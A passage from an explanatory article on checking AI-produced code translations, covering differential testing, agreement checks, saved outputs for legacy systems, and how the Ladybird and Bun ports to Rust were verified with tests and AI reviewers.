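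Differential testing, like an agreement check, depends on good inputs. The source program may also contain bugs that the developer wants to remove, in which case a difference between its output and the translation's can be an improvement.

*Beyond Translation Accuracy* (2026) examines "false failures", in which a translation fails because of the testing set-up rather than the translated code. The study covered 6,164 translated programs and about 600 initial failures by GPT-4o. Three annotators inspected 150 of those failures by hand, checking compiler settings, missing library links, the conversion of tests between languages and run-time conditions. They left the translated code unchanged. Each annotator read a separate part of the sample, so the study did not measure whether they would have reached the same verdicts.

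If the developer forgets to link a mathematics library, every translation fails to build. A comparison with the source program then raises a false alarm for all of them, while an agreement check that groups identical errors together may report perfect agreement. Testing whether a few known correct programs pass would reveal the problem in either case.

### When the old program can't run

A company may no longer have the machine that its old software needs, or the licence for a library. The program may control equipment that nobody wants to operate for a test. Comparing translations with each other is then more attractive, but it works only if the translations can run:

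| Situation | Does the old program run? | Do the translations run? | What the developer can compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contained function in a current language | Yes | Yes | Each translation with the old program |
| Program for a retired mainframe | No | Yes | The translations with each other, or with saved outputs |
| Program that is available for only a few test runs | Sometimes | Yes | The translations with each other, then the doubtful inputs with the old program |
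| Fragment that calls missing code | No | No | Only the text, unless the developer writes stand-ins for the missing code |

The situation in the last row is common in research. The Java and C# functions on which CodeT5 did well come from larger projects. They have no unit tests, and translating them can require names that the projects define elsewhere. If a function can't run because the code around it is missing, its translations usually can't either, so their behaviour can't be compared with each other's or with the source's. Comparing the text of the translations is a weak substitute for comparing their behaviour. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Code Translation Technique* found that correct and incorrect translations differ less in CodeBLEU score when they come from language models than when they come from older trained translators.

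If the original program no longer runs, its saved outputs can be used to test the translation. For example, if a bank has ten years of account statements and the transactions behind them, each statement is a test with a known answer. But a rule that applied to nobody in those years has no test. The developer can look for errors in such a rule by running an agreement check on invented inputs.

Combining the methods is probably most useful when test runs are limited. Suppose a company can spare 50 runs on its mainframe. The developer first runs five translations on 10,000 inputs, which takes little compute, and finds that they disagree on 30. Running the old program on those 30 shows which translations are wrong. The developer can use the other 20 runs to look for shared errors on inputs where all five agree.

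### How developers checked two large ports

The web browser Ladybird provides one of the clearest recent examples of comparing a translation with a running source program. In *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (2026), lead developer Andreas Kling announced that the project would rewrite parts of the browser in Rust. It began with the part of the JavaScript engine that reads a script and turns it into bytecode, a list of simple instructions the engine carries out. The port came to about 25,000 lines and took two weeks, according to heise online's *Ladybird browser integrates Rust with AI help*. Kling steered the coding agents Claude Code and Codex with hundreds of small prompts, then had different models check the result for mistakes.

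Kling required the C++ and Rust versions to produce exactly the same bytecode. Ladybird (2026) reports that they did on 52,898 tests from test262, the standard test suite for JavaScript, and on 12,461 of the project's own tests, with no regressions. This is stricter than comparing what the scripts print, because two different lists of instructions can give the same result on one run and different results on another, whereas identical bytecode behaves identically in the same engine. The comparison also needs no expected answers, so any script from the web could be another test.

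If the 65,359 tests were a random sample of scripts, finding no differences would mean, with 95% confidence, that less than about 0.005% of scripts produce different bytecode. The tests aren't a random sample, but they come from a conformance suite, which deliberately covers unusual parts of the language and so is better at finding errors than ordinary scripts are. The task also suited the method because turning a script into bytecode has one clear output and, according to heise online, these components work fairly independently of the rest of the browser.

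Bun has no such single output, because it also reads files, opens network connections and starts other programs. Sumner relied on tests and review. Bun's test suite is written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run against both the Zig and Rust versions. Before the port, Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust. He then ran a trial on three of the 1,448 files. One instance of Claude wrote each Rust file, and at least two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw the changes but not the reasoning behind them, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

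The reviewers caught errors that comparing outputs could easily have missed. In one case, the Rust code passed a pipe to a library that closes it a moment later, but Rust freed the pipe's memory immediately. The library would then have used the freed memory and freed it again. The code still compiled. Freed memory often keeps its old contents for a while, so a faulty program can give the right output in most test runs.

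Like an agreement check, this procedure uses several model calls with separate contexts, but it uses them to criticize a single translation of each file, so there were no alternative versions to compare. There was also no second port done without reviewers, so it is unclear how many of the errors the tests would have caught anyway.

Sumner wanted the Rust code to look like a mechanical conversion of the Zig code. The resemblance makes the two versions easier to check side by side, but it may also have contributed to the port's 19 known regressions, most of which were in code that looked alike in both languages. Translations from several prompts would probably have kept many of the same lines, since all the prompts would have included the instruction to match the Zig code closely.

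Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has run on the Rust version since a release on June 17. Willison (2026) found signs of the new version in his own installation. He quotes Sumner's remark that startup became 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Wide use exercises the program in ways no test suite does, but it reveals crashes better than small errors in results, which users may never connect with the port.
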